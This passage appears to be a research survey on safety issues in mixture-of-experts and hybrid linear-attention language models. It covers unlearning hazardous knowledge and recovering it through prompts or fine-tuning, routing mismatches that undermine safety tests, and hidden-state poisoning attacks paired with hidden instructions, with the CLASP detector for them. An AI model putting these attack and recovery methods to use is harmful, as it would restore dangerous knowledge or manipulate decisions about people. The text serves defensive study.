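The method then gives extra weight to the retain tokens that use those experts. If 20 out of 1,000 retain tokens use the expert in the example, a weight of 20 on each raises its weighted share from 2% to 40%, which matches the forget set. One retain token can use several selected experts, so TRACE finds all the weights $\alpha_i \ge 1$ together by minimising

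$$\left\lVert \tfrac{1}{N_r} M^{\top}\alpha - p^f \right\rVert^2 + \gamma\,\lVert \alpha - 1\rVert^2.$$

The matrix $M$ records which selected experts each retain token uses, and $p^f$ lists each selected expert's share of forget tokens. The last term keeps the weights from growing too large. This step added about 5% to the training time. In the table, WMDP is the average over the biology and cybersecurity questions.

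| Method | Qwen1.5-MoE: WMDP | MMLU | DeepSeek-V2-Lite: WMDP | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 53.9% | 59.5% | 49.0% | 56.7% |
| Gradient difference, all parameters | 25.6% | 23.0% | 31.3% | 37.2% |
| SEUF | 26.1% | 49.2% | 28.3% | 45.5% |
| Gradient difference, selected experts only | 26.6% | 57.3% | 24.9% | 53.4% |
| TRACE | 27.1% | 58.2% | 26.4% | 55.4% |

TRACE makes the models forget nearly everything the test measures and lowers MMLU by little more than a point. But most of the benefit comes from selecting experts, which accounts for 34 of the 35 points saved on Qwen and 16 of the 18 on DeepSeek. The new weights mattered more when the researchers made Qwen3-30B-A3B forget the Harry Potter books. With them, the model's score on related knowledge it should keep rose from 55 to 66. This is higher than the original model's 62 because the model learned more about the subject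 from the retain data.

These results seem to conflict with those of Zhuang and colleagues, who found that updating several experts in different layers severely degraded DeepSeek-V2-Lite. But for that comparison they used gradient ascent, which has no retain term, and they also trained the routers.

### Is routing really to blame for the damage?

All three papers start from the observation that ordinary unlearning ruins MoE models. But Xie and colleagues found that plain gradient difference, with no special treatment of experts, did about as well as TRACE when they replaced the generic Wikipedia text in the retain set with harmless biology and cybersecurity text. The router sends such text to more of the same experts as the forget set, so it protects the experts that unlearning would otherwise damage.

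Newer models also seem to lose less general ability. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) ran plain RMU on Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. The cybersecurity score fell from 57.6% to 27.5%, but MMLU fell only from 82.4% to 81.8%. Zhu and colleagues had found that the same method halved the older Qwen3-30B-A3B's MMLU score. Jin and colleagues used a learning rate one sixth as high and picked the checkpoint with the best balance between the two tests. Because the models also differ, the comparison doesn't show that either choice prevented the collapse. But if careful tuning can prevent it, the collapse is not inherent in the architecture.

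The comparisons with dense models are weak too. Zhu and colleagues took their dense results from earlier papers on Zephyr-7B and Llama-2-7B, and Zhuang and colleagues compared models from different developers. Expert selection shift is measurable, but it is still unclear how much harder it makes unlearning.

### Does the knowledge come back?

A low score right after unlearning may only mean that the knowledge is still there but the model can't access it. Expert forcing can check for this, but an attacker may only need prompts, which require no access to the weights. Zhu and colleagues gave the models five worked examples before each question, or rephrased the question as a poem. This raised the unrestricted model's accuracy from 26% to 37 or 38%, as much as forcing did. The same prompts raised the accuracy of GRIP's model from 24% to 28 or 29%.

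Zhuang and colleagues tried GCG, an automated search for text that makes a model begin its answer with a chosen phrase. It recovered nothing from a DeepSeek model treated with SEUF. But GCG is designed to overcome refusals, and making a model start with "Sure, here is the answer" does not by itself recover a forgotten answer. Xie and colleagues report no recovery test for TRACE.

None of the three papers tests whether unlearning survives further training, which matters most for open-weight models. The best evidence comes from Jin and colleagues, who fine-tuned unlearned MoE models on 250 million tokens of ordinary instruction data with the life-science material removed. RMU had reduced Intern-S2's biology score from 83.4% to 37.4%, and fine-tuning brought it back to 82.0%. Most of the nine existing methods they tried either removed little knowledge, ruined the model, or lost much of their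 effect after fine-tuning. SEUF, GRIP and TRACE were not among the nine. GRIP may do somewhat better because it changes more of the relevant experts, but later training can still change those weights again.

Dense models have the same weakness. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026) reports that in several Llama and Zephyr models, the unlearning methods that looked best before a relearning attack showed the largest rise in scores on the removed knowledge after it. Not every rise is recovered knowledge. In one Zephyr model that gradient ascent had badly damaged, the attack also raised general accuracy from 26% to 55%, so part of the rise came from restoring the model's general ability.

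*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) offers an explanation that does not involve routers: most methods change a model's representations along their dominant directions, and those changes are easy to reverse. Changes along minor directions last longer. GRIP works with any unlearning objective, so a developer could combine it with one that targets the minor directions.

### Experts made to be removed

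Another approach is to train the model so that certain knowledge ends up in certain experts, then delete those experts. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) describes a model for organisations that want to contribute to training without handing over their data. Each owner gets the same public model, adds a copy of its feed-forward networks as a second expert, and trains only that copy and its router vector, while the attention layers and the public expert stay frozen. The developer then combines all the owners' experts and router vectors into one model without joint training.

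If an owner withdraws their data, the developer deletes that owner's expert and its router vector. No other parameter depended on the data, so the deletion is exact. This guarantee is much stronger than any method above can give, but it covers only the owner's documents, not the facts in them. If the public training data include the same laboratory technique, it remains in the model. To use this design to remove hazardous knowledge, a developer would have to separate the hazardous text from the rest before training.

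The design also loses much of the reduction in computation that makes MoE models attractive. The largest version uses 20 billion of its 37 billion parameters for each token, while most of the prominent open models use less than a fifteenth of theirs.

Later designs relax some of these requirements. *Training-Free Dynamic Upcycling of Expert Language Models* (2026) combines finished domain models by computing the router from statistics summed across domains. To remove a domain, the developer subtracts its statistics and recomputes the router. The attention layers must also be combined reversibly, which can be done by averaging their weights. With three models, the developer multiplies the average by three, subtracts the unwanted model's weights and divides by two.

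*EMO* (2026) describes a pretraining method that needs no domain labels. The router picks a pool of experts for each document, and every token in that document must use experts from the pool. As a result, groups of experts specialise in different kinds of text. But the method does not force all the hazardous knowledge into one group, so removing a group would not give FlexOlmo's guarantee.

Jin and colleagues' own method, REX, works on models that have already been trained. In each layer, it copies the eight experts that the model uses most for hazardous text relative to general text, and weakens the originals by scaling them down. It then trains only the copies on hazardous text. When it trains the original experts on general text, it makes the copies unavailable so that the model learns to do without them. Two penalties steer the router towards this division. Finally, the developer deletes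 the copies and runs a light round of RMU on the remaining experts.

Deletion alone lowered Qwen3.5-35B-A3B's biology score only from 83.2% to 62.9%, and the RMU step then brought it down to 32.4%. MMLU fell from 82.4% to 77.2%, mostly in biology and health subjects. Putting the copies back restored the biology score to 80.8%, so a developer can keep a full version for authorised researchers.

The table gives biology scores before and after the same 250 million tokens of fine-tuning.

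| | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 26B-A4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 83.2% → 84.0% | 83.4% → 84.5% | 78.9% → 78.8% |
| RMU | 44.1% → 78.3% | 37.4% → 82.0% | 29.2% → 60.8% |
| REX, copies deleted before fine-tuning | 32.4% → 63.0% | 29.6% → 64.6% | 33.6% → 55.7% |
| REX, copies attached during fine-tuning, then deleted | 32.4% → 42.8% | 29.6% → 55.0% | 33.6% → 41.3% |

Jin and colleagues emphasise the last row, in which the copies absorb much of what the model relearns and the developer then deletes them again. Someone who downloads the public model doesn't have the copies, so the row above is a better guide to what happens after release. REX still does better than RMU in that row, but about half or more of the lost accuracy returns, even though the retraining data contains no life science. An attacker who trained on virology papers would probably recover more.

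An expert may not be the best unit to delete, because many experts mix unrelated subjects. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) ranks individual neurons by their importance to a domain. Setting the top 10% for one domain to zero greatly reduced performance on that domain's tasks, while removing the same number of unimportant neurons reduced it only slightly. Some of the top neurons also serve other domains, so deleting them would harm performance there too.

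Unlearning in hybrid and state-space models raises partly different problems. The running memory of a state-space or linear-attention layer holds only the current text, so any lasting knowledge is in the weights, as in other layers. A hybrid with dense feed-forward layers has no router, so unlearning can't cause expert selection shift. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B is a hybrid that uses linear attention in most of its layers, but REX freezes those layers while it moves knowledge into the copies. The REX experiments therefore don't show how much hazardous knowledge the linear-attention layers store, or whether unlearning could remove it.

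## Routing that changes between training, testing and use

Unlearning and safety training can shift routing because they change a model's weights. But even with unchanged weights, an MoE model can route the same text to different experts if the program running it rounds a number differently. Developers noticed this when training runs collapsed. It also matters for safety testing, since the tested and deployed models may have the same weights but run on different systems.

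### How rounding swaps experts

Picking the top $k$ experts is a discontinuous operation. Suppose experts $i$ and $j$ are almost tied for the last place among the selected experts, and either would get the weight $g$. If a minute change in the scores replaces $i$ with $j$, the layer's output changes by about

$$g\,\big(E_j(x) - E_i(x)\big),$$

however small the change in the scores was. In a dense layer, halving a small disturbance roughly halves its effect, so a tiny disturbance has a tiny effect on that layer's output.

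The disturbances come from rounding. Language models do much of their arithmetic in low-precision formats such as bfloat16, which stores each number in 16 bits. Between 2 and 4, neighbouring bfloat16 values are 1/64 apart, or about 0.016. If two experts score 2.000 and 2.001, both scores therefore round to 2, and the software's tie-breaking rule determines which one runs.

Rounding also makes a sum depend on the order in which its terms are added. In bfloat16, adding 1/128 to 2 gives 2, because the exact result is halfway between two bfloat16 values and rounds down. Adding another 1/128 gives 2 again. But adding the two small numbers first gives 1/64, and the total is then 2 + 1/64. If this sum is one expert's router score and another expert's score is exactly 2, the scores tie under the first order, and the sum is higher under the second. Engineers can compute router scores in a more precise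 format, which makes exact ties rarer, but the router's input still contains rounding differences from earlier layers.

### Two engines, two sets of experts

In reinforcement learning, the model writes responses, a grader scores them, and training makes the tokens of the better responses more likely. Developers typically use two programs: an inference engine such as SGLang, which generates the responses quickly, and a training engine such as Megatron, which processes the same text again to compute the gradients that determine how the weights change. Both programs start from the same weights but do their arithmetic differently.

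In *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured how often routing differs between SGLang, the inference engine, and Megatron, the training engine. They used Qwen3-30B-A3B in SGLang to answer 2,048 mathematics problems, then ran the same text through the model in Megatron. About 10% of the routers' decisions differed. Since every token passes through 48 routers, 94% of tokens had a different expert in at least one layer.

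The swaps affected the model's predictions too. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two engines' token probabilities was 0.0015 for the MoE model, compared with 0.0006 for the dense model Qwen3-8B. Tokens whose probability differed between engines by more than a factor of two were about ten times as common in the MoE model. The two models could differ for other reasons, but when Ma and colleagues forced Megatron to use the experts that SGLang had picked, the MoE model's divergence fell to 0.00075. So some mismatch occurs in any model, and routing roughly doubles it in this one.

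Routing also changes because training changes the weights. Developers often split a large batch of responses into several parts and update the model after each part, so the later parts come from an outdated version of the model. In *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues on Alibaba's Qwen team (2025) found that about 10% of the experts picked for a response changed after a single update. This is a larger shift than the 10% difference between engines, because Ma and colleagues counted a routing decision as different if any of its eight experts differed. If usually only one does, changing engines replaces about 1% of the experts.

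To correct for both kinds of mismatch, training methods can weight each token by how much its probability has changed since the model generated it. A second paper from the Qwen team, by Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2025), *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs*, splits this ratio into two factors:

$$\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y_t)}{\mu_{\text{old}}(y_t)} = \frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t)}{\mu_{\text{old}}(y_t)} \times \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t)}.$$

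Here $\mu$ is the inference engine's probability for token $y_t$, and $\pi$ is the training engine's. If a token had a probability of 0.5 when the model generated it, and the training engine gives it 0.4 with the same weights and 0.2 after an update, the ratio is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. Switching to a different expert can change either factor abruptly.

### Replaying the recorded experts

Ma and colleagues propose recording which experts the inference engine picks and making the training engine use the same ones. If $R$ is the recorded set of experts and $s_i$ are the training engine's own scores, the weights are

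$$g_i = \frac{\exp(s_i)}{\sum_{j \in R}\exp(s_j)} \quad \text{for } i \in R.$$

Suppose the inference engine picked experts 2 and 7, but the training engine's scores are 2.00 for expert 2, 1.01 for expert 5 and 1.00 for expert 7. Without replay, the training engine would use experts 2 and 5. With replay, it uses experts 2 and 7, weighted 0.73 and 0.27. The router can still learn because these weights depend on its current scores.

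The table shows what replay did for GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method. The scores are the percentage of problems solved.

| Model and task | Updates per batch | Collapse without replay | Best score without replay | Best score with replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, fine-tuned, maths | 1 | step 60 | 62.2 | 71.8 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, base, maths | 1 | step 105 | 61.7 | 70.7 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, fine-tuned, maths | 8 | step 120 | 48.8 | 68.1 |
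| Qwen3-30B-A3B, software | – | step 90 | 31.8 | 38.6 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite, maths | – | step 100 | 23.6 | 26.4 |

None of the runs with replay collapsed. In one run without it, the two engines eventually differed by more than a factor of two on over 10% of tokens. With replay, that share stayed below 0.01%. Picking each run's best checkpoint favours runs that last longer, so the scores overstate the benefit somewhat, but the collapses are hard to dispute. Replay slowed training by only about 3%.

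The Qwen team's second paper partly contradicts this. Zheng, Lin and colleagues trained a model of the same size for hundreds of thousands of GPU hours. With one update per batch, replay brought no gain over a simple method that corrected for the probability ratio, and without that correction training collapsed even with replay. With two or more updates per batch, training needed both replay and a limit on how far each update could go. They suggest that the earlier experiments were too short to show this and ran inference at higher precision, which makes the mismatch smaller. Both groups find that replay helps with several updates per batch.

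Replay removes a mismatch between generating text and learning from it, but introduces another between the model in training and the model in use. It trains the model with experts that its router would not always pick, and after training the router picks freely again. Zheng, Lin and colleagues describe this as a bias in the training objective.

GSPO, the method in the first Qwen paper, copes with changes in routing without replay. It uses a single ratio for the whole response $y$, averaged over its $|y|$ tokens:

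$$s = \left(\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(y)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y)}\right)^{1/|y|}.$$

If one token in a response of 10,000 becomes ten times as probable, $s$ rises by 0.02%. *Rethinking GSPO* (2025) argues that this averaging would keep the ratio stable even if 10% of the tokens switched experts. That is true only if the resulting changes in token probability mostly cancel out. If those tokens all became half as probable, $s$ would fall by about 7%, some 200 times the drop that GSPO allows before it limits an update. In practice GSPO seems to work. Ma and colleagues saw no collapse with it, though adding replay raised the average score from 66.8 to 69.0.

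Several developers use replay. According to *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), DeepSeek has made training use the recorded experts since a model version from March 2025, and found this crucial for stability. *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) calls replay the most important change that MoE models need for stable reinforcement learning. ZAYA1-8B runs only one expert per token, so switching to a different expert replaces the entire routed output. But *Miles v0.1* (2026) describes a training system in which replay is optional. The system's reference run for GLM-5.2, a large MoE model, does not use it.

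In safety training, a model might write a harmful answer with one expert while the correction goes to another, leaving the first uncorrected. This is an inference, because these experiments trained models on mathematics and software tasks and did not measure refusals. If engines differ on only about 1% of expert choices, most corrections should still reach the right experts. The routing shortcut that Liang and colleagues found in safety training looks like a bigger problem.

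### Outputs that depend on other users' requests

A model that always picks its most probable token should give the same answer to the same prompt every time, but on a commercial server it often doesn't. Thinking Machines Lab, a company, explained why in a 2025 post quoted by Willison (2025). Servers process many requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the software divides up its sums, so other people's traffic changes the rounding of everyone's results. In *Batch-Invariant Kernels*, Chugh describes a test in which 1,000 outputs agree for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 continue one way and eight another.

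All of this can happen without a router, and Thinking Machines Lab demonstrated its remedy on Qwen3-8B, a dense model. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that batch size, the number of chips and the type of chip can all change a model's answers. The effect is strongest in reasoning models, where a rounding difference in an early token can lead to a different chain of thought.

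Routing probably makes such splits more common, since it amplifies rounding differences between engines. This is an inference, because Ma and colleagues compared two engines, not batches of different sizes.

Some older MoE designs allowed a stronger kind of interference. They gave each expert a fixed capacity, and tokens that arrived after an expert was full skipped it. In Google's Switch Transformer from 2021, each token goes to one expert, and each expert's capacity is the average number of tokens per expert multiplied by a safety factor. With 64 tokens, eight experts and a factor of 1.25, each expert accepts 10 tokens. If 10 tokens from another user's text in the same batch have already filled the expert your token is routed to, your token gets no expert computation in that layer. Your result can therefore depend on what the other user wrote, not just on the number of requests, and an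 attacker who knew the routing could in principle fill an expert on purpose. Dense models don't allow this kind of interference because every token uses the same feed-forward network.

DeepSeek-V4's published software rules out both effects. *DeepSeek-V4* describes batch-invariant routines, which produce the same output for a token, to the last bit, wherever it is in a batch. A capacity limit shared between users would break that guarantee. To make the routines batch-invariant, DeepSeek's engineers replaced the standard matrix multiplication library and mostly gave up a technique that splits long sums differently depending on the batch. For attention, they wrote two routines that add numbers in the same order, one for full workloads and one for the remainder.

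They also made the gradient computation deterministic, so that repeating a training step gives the same result, and aimed for bit-for-bit agreement between training and inference. Such agreement should stop the training and inference engines from picking different experts when they have the same weights, but it can't stop routing from changing after the weights are updated.

DeepSeek describes the loss of speed as minimal, but its engineers wrote much of this software specially for this purpose. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports that deterministic inference is 34% slower on average in SGLang, which supports many models, and 61.5% slower in the original Thinking Machines version. Zheng, Lin and colleagues note that operators often switch deterministic routines off to serve more requests. A company that hosts DeepSeek-V4's weights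 on different software doesn't automatically get the guarantee.

### Does a safety test describe the deployed model?

A safety team usually reports an average, such as the share of jailbreaks that succeed. Variation between batches should have little effect on this average, because it acts like a small amount of extra sampling noise, and its effect shrinks when the team repeats the test.

A difference between the test system and the deployed one is more serious, because repeating the test doesn't remove it. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (Verma, 2026) cites a 2026 study by Pape and colleagues in which changing only the inference engine moved the jailbreak success rate by 8.9 percentage points. Part of the variation between engines came from default settings, which a careful team can correct, and part came from numerical differences. The result doesn't show that routing was responsible,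 since engines can produce different outputs with dense models too.

It is unknown how much routing adds to this. Fayyaz and colleagues showed that refusals can depend on which experts run, but they did it by pushing router scores in the same direction on every prompt. Rounding mostly swaps nearly tied experts, in no consistent direction, and in a model that runs eight experts the swapped one usually has a small weight. Such swaps probably wouldn't change a firm refusal, but they might change a borderline one, and a test that runs each prompt once would still record that prompt as safe. A good experiment would run the same jailbreaks on two engines, with and without replayed experts, and count how many refusals change.

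Lower precision is likely to matter more than the order in which numbers are added. If a developer tests a model at 16 bits and then serves it at 4 bits to save memory, the router scores can change much more. DeepSeek avoids this in V4's reinforcement learning by generating responses with the same 4-bit weights that it deploys. People who download a model may compress it in their own way, and then they use a slightly different model from the one the developer tested.

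Individual failures are harder to deal with than averages. If an agent does something dangerous once in 10,000 runs, investigators will want to reproduce that run exactly. Saving the prompt and the random seed may not be enough, because the result could also depend on the batch. Investigators could also save a record of which experts the model used for each token. At four bytes per choice, as in *Miles v0.1*, this takes about 49 megabytes for a 32,000-token response from a model with 48 layers and eight experts per layer. In experiments by Ma and colleagues, replaying the expert choices reduced the mismatch between engines almost to the dense model's level but not to zero, so exact reproduction would still require deterministic software.

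Researchers often don't record basic details of how they ran a model. Pape and colleagues found 9,018 machine-learning papers that ran language models locally. Of those that released no code, only about 36% named the inference engine in the text, according to Verma.

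## Linear attention and state-space layers: a fixed-size memory

Linear-attention and state-space layers have a fixed-size memory, so later text in a long conversation can overwrite a developer's instruction given at the start. This memory is also harder to inspect than a list of stored tokens.

### How the memory updates

A state-space layer such as Mamba has a state $h$, which is a list of numbers. For each new token with input $x_t$, it computes

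$$h_t = A_t\,h_{t-1} + B_t\,x_t, \qquad y_t = C_t\,h_t.$$

At each token, the layer multiplies the old state by a transition $A_t$ and adds a term for the new input. It then uses $C_t$ to compute the output $y_t$ from the new state. If the transition multiplies one component of the state by 0.99 at every step, 37% of that component's content is left after 100 tokens. At 0.9, about 0.003% is left. Older state-space models used the same transition for every token. Mamba computes the transition from the token, so the model can learn to retain some text and let other text fade.

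Linear attention stores a matrix $S$ instead of a list. In its simplest form, each token adds the product of its value and its key, and a later query reads the matrix:

$$S_t = S_{t-1} + v_t k_t^{\top}, \qquad o_t = S_t\,q_t = \sum_{i \le t} v_i\,(k_i \cdot q_t).$$

The sum on the right is the weighted sum of ordinary attention without the exponentials and the division. Leaving those out lets the layer add everything up in advance and discard the individual keys and values. Mamba-2 has nearly the same form but multiplies $S_{t-1}$ by a decay factor $\alpha_t$ between 0 and 1.

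Yang, Kautz and Hatamizadeh (2024), in *Gated Delta Networks*, combined fading with the delta rule, which replaces what the memory holds under a key instead of adding to it:

$$S_t = \alpha_t\,S_{t-1}\,(I - \beta_t\,k_t k_t^{\top}) + \beta_t\,v_t k_t^{\top}.$$

Keys have length 1 here. When $\beta_t$ is 1, the bracket erases everything stored under $k_t$, and the last term writes the new value. A smaller $\beta_t$ replaces only part of the old value. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models use this layer, Gated DeltaNet. Kimi Delta Attention, the layer in Kimi K3, has the same form except that each dimension of the key has its own fading factor, as *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) describes. This lets Kimi's layer keep some kinds of content longer than others. Both designs use the single number $\beta_t$ to control both erasing and writing. Nvidia's *Gated DeltaNet-2* controls them separately, because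 it is hard to edit a compressed memory without scrambling its existing contents.

For example, suppose each key has two numbers and each value has one, so the whole memory is two numbers. Nothing fades and $\beta$ is 1. The layer first stores the value 5 under the key (1, 0), which makes the memory (5, 0). To store 2 under the key (0.6, 0.8), it first looks up what the memory already holds there, which is 5 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 3. That is 1 too high, so it subtracts 1 times the key, and the memory becomes (4.4, −0.8). Reading under the second key now gives 4.4 × 0.6 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 2, but reading under the first key gives 4.4 instead of 5.

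The second write changed the value stored under the first key because the two keys overlap. Without the delta rule, the result would have been worse, and reading the memory would have returned 6.2 for the first key and 5 for the second. A second key of (0, 1) would have left the first value intact, but two dimensions allow only two keys at right angles, so any third key overlaps with at least one of them.

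### What the memory loses

As codepointer explains in *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*, each head of a linear-attention layer in Kimi K3 stores a 128-by-128 matrix of numbers. The matrix has room for 128 keys at right angles to each other, or about one for every 7,800 tokens of a million-token text. An ordinary cache with keys and values of length 128 would hold 64 tokens in the same memory. A model has many heads and layers, and each head can store more than 128 keys if they are nearly at right angles and small errors are acceptable, as in superposition. But past some text length, the errors must grow, whatever the update rule.

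When its fixed-size memory fills up, a layer can keep everything, which makes the stored items harder to tell apart, or let old content fade to make room. Yang and colleagues compared the options in models with 1.3 billion parameters, which had to retrieve one item from a longer text. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for texts of about 4,000 tokens.

| Layer | Passkey in repetitive filler | Number in ordinary text | Long identifier in ordinary text |
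|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaNet (delta rule, no fading) | 99.0 | 18.6 | 22.4 |
| Mamba-2 (fading, no delta rule) | 65.4 | 56.2 | 4.6 |
| Gated DeltaNet (both) | 91.4 | 92.2 | 27.6 |

Without fading, the memory works very well when the surrounding text contains almost nothing to store, and badly when it contains a lot. Fading alone loses even the passkey. The combination does best on ordinary text, but it still fails on long identifiers at 4,000 tokens, although it got 86.6% of them right at 1,000. These are small models from 2024, so their scores are little guide to how much text a current model can handle. The order of difficulty probably carries over better. A fixed-size memory loses exact strings that can't be reconstructed from the rest of the text, so it might keep the gist of an instruction never to pay a certain account but lose the account number.

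Hybrids keep some full-attention layers to make up for this. *Kimi Linear* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), from Moonshot AI, compares a hybrid with 48 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, to a full-attention model trained by the same recipe. The hybrid scored higher on every task evaluated and needed up to 75% less cache. This is an unusually clean comparison, although Moonshot was testing its own design and measured only ability. MiniMax judged its own hybrids less favourably, but they used a different linear-attention layer and fewer full-attention layers.

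According to Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, Kimi K3.1 Pro keeps the 69 linear-attention layers of Kimi K3 but replaces all 24 full-attention layers with sparse-attention layers. Results about K3's full-attention layers may therefore not apply to K3.1 Pro, even though the two models have the same number of parameters.

### Which layers do the looking up

Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026), in *Who Asks, Who Answers*, found that both the full-attention layers of a hybrid and its other layers contribute to retrieval. They gave hybrid models a dictionary of eight entries, such as "mango=wood", and asked for the value of one key.

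Most of their experiments used Qwen3.5-9B, which has 32 layers in a repeating pattern of three Gated DeltaNet layers and one full-attention layer. First they cut off the upper part of the model and read the answer from the remaining layers. Accuracy was at chance with 19 layers, and adding the twentieth, a full-attention layer, raised it two thirds of the way to the whole model's level. Scores on general-knowledge tests rose much more gradually as layers were added. This confirms that a full-attention layer does the lookup.

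The three linear-attention layers just below the full-attention layer determine what it looks up. Zeng and colleagues ran two prompts with the same dictionary, one asking about "banana" and the other about "ginger", and copied the output of those three layers at the last token from the first prompt into the second. In 99 of 100 pairs, the model then answered the first prompt's question. Copying only the three layers' memory from just before the last token had this effect equally often, while copying the memory of two other groups of layers had no effect. The three layers mainly affect the full-attention layer's query. That layer picked the right entry only about half the time when its query was computed without them, but it always picked the right entry when its keys were computed without them.

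An analyst who inspects only the full-attention layers of a hybrid can therefore see which entry the model attended to, but not why. In a dense transformer, the analyst could trace the query back through the attention patterns of earlier layers, but in a hybrid, tracing it back leads to a compressed memory.

The same experiments show that simpler tests can mislead. Disabling the three layers left accuracy on the main version of the task at 100%, because later full-attention layers recovered the answer. Yet the first lookup layer's attention to the correct entry dropped from 0.83 to 0.06. Checking only the answer would have suggested that the three layers did nothing. Copying the output of any one of them also had no effect, so a layer-by-layer search would have missed them too. In the two largest models, Qwen3.5-27B and Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, several groups of layers share this function. Zeng and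 colleagues had to copy all the relevant groups at once to redirect 98% of answers in the first model and 75% in the second.

Different designs seem to learn much the same computation, which is more encouraging for people who build interpretability tools. IBM's Granite 4.0 hybrids use Mamba-2 layers. When Zeng and colleagues removed the corresponding layers from a small Granite model, its accuracy fell to 1%. They then put in the ones from Qwen3.5-0.8B and fitted a linear map to translate between the two models' vectors, which brought accuracy to 92%. A transplant from a larger Granite model into Qwen3.5-9B worked much less well, raising accuracy from 35% to 46%, compared with 75% for the intact part of the model they tested.

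These results all come from prompts with eight short entries, which a fixed-size memory can hold easily. They explain well how the layers cooperate when there is plenty of room. The layers may cooperate differently after a hundred thousand tokens, when the memory is crowded, and that case matters more for agents.

### Inspecting a memory without an attention pattern

Many interpretability methods don't need attention patterns. Steering adds a vector to the residual stream and a probe reads from it, and recurrent models such as Mamba also have a residual stream. In 2024, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose tested whether methods developed for transformers, including steering and probes, work on these models, and Sen Sharma, Atkinson and Bau looked for where Mamba recalls facts. Zeng and colleagues report that several of the methods transferred and that the second group localised factual recall.

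What a linear-attention layer lacks is the set of weights $a_{t,s}$ that a full-attention layer computes for every pair of tokens. They are positive and sum to one, and an analyst can check at a glance whether a layer looked at a particular sentence. (A high weight doesn't prove that the sentence affected the answer, but it is a good place to start.) A substitute does exist. Unrolling the Gated DeltaNet update gives the weight of token $i$ in the output at token $t$:

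$$w_{t,i} = \beta_i\,k_i^{\top}\left[\prod_{j=i+1}^{t}\alpha_j\,(I-\beta_j\,k_jk_j^{\top})\right]q_t.$$

In the two-number example, reading under the first key gave 4.4. The formula gives the first token a weight of 0.64, so it contributes 5 × 0.64 = 3.2, and the second a weight of 0.6, so it contributes 2 × 0.6 = 1.2. These weights sum to 1.24, and weights can be negative in other cases, so they are not shares of the layer's attention. Each weight also depends on every write after its token. Computing the weights for all pairs of tokens in a long text would require the quadratic computation that the design avoids.

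*DeltaTrace* (2026) describes a method for Gated DeltaNet that needs less computation. It compares the original text with a reference text and works backwards from a change in the output to the tokens that caused it. Each update multiplies quantities that have both changed, so the change in their product has to be divided between them. Suppose a fading factor goes from 0.5 to 0.9 and the stored value from 10 to 20, so their product goes from 5 to 18. If the factor changes first, it accounts for 4 of the increase of 13 and the value for 9. If the value changes first, the factor accounts for 8 and the value for 5. DeltaTrace averages the two orders, which gives 6 for the factor and 7 for the value, and passes the value's share back to earlier tokens. The shares always add up to the real change, which is not true of methods based on derivatives, but they depend on the choice of reference text.

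The update rule also shows how long the memory can last. *Understanding Mamba-3 Through Oscillatory Dynamics* (2026) proves that one step of Kimi Delta Attention multiplies each component of the memory, in suitable coordinates, by a factor $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. If the factor stayed the same, half of the component would be gone after

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.5}{\ln \lambda}$$

tokens, or 69 tokens for a factor of 0.99 and 693 for 0.999. The factors and the coordinates change with every token, so this is only a snapshot. Still, a developer could use it to notice that a model is about to lose its early instructions, even without being able to tell what the memory contains.

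The contents of the memory remain hard to interpret. A full-attention cache has a separate entry for each token, so an analyst can delete one and see what changes, but a linear-attention memory has no such entries. It can also carry intermediate results that the model never wrote down. Copying a memory from one prompt to another, as Zeng and colleagues did, can show that the memory contains a particular piece of information, but only if the analyst already suspects what that information is.

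### Attacks on the memory and detectors for them

An attacker can write text that disrupts such a model's memory, so that it loses information it read earlier. Le Mercier, Demeester and Develder (2026), in *CLASP*, call this weakness hidden state poisoning and built the first detector designed for it. They are most concerned about documents that combine such text with a hidden instruction, which they report hybrids then follow more often. Their example is a company that uses a language model to screen job applications, where every applicant has a motive to manipulate the result.

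CLASP checks a document before the main model reads it. It runs the text through a separate copy of Mamba, whose internal outputs differ between disruptive strings and ordinary words. It summarises those outputs for each token in up to 409 numbers, and a classifier made of decision trees turns them into a score. CLASP flags the document if any token scores above a threshold.

Le Mercier and colleagues trained and tested the detector on 2,483 résumés, each in three versions: the original, one with one or two disruptive strings, and one with harmless sentences in the same places. The third version keeps the detector from learning to flag any out-of-place text. They wrote 15 disruptive strings and tested the detector on strings it had not seen in training. The false-alarm rates in the table follow from their reported precision and the two-to-one ratio of harmless to harmful résumés.

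| Disruptive strings in the test | Harmful résumés caught | Harmless résumés flagged |
|---|---|---|
| All seen in training | 99.4% | 0.4% |
| One string new | 96.3% | 1.1% |
| Five similar strings new, easiest group | 98.7% | 1.1% |
| Five similar strings new, hardest group | 82.6% | 9.2% |

When attacks are rare, even a false-alarm rate of 0.4% can mean that most flagged applicants are honest. If 100 of 100,000 applicants tried this, CLASP would catch 99 of them and also flag about 400 honest ones. With strings like those in the hardest group, it would catch 83 and flag about 9,200 honest applicants. The detector most often makes mistakes on semicolons, dashes, the word "I" and words such as "System", so it could disadvantage people who use these often. Le Mercier and colleagues therefore recommend that a person review every flagged document.

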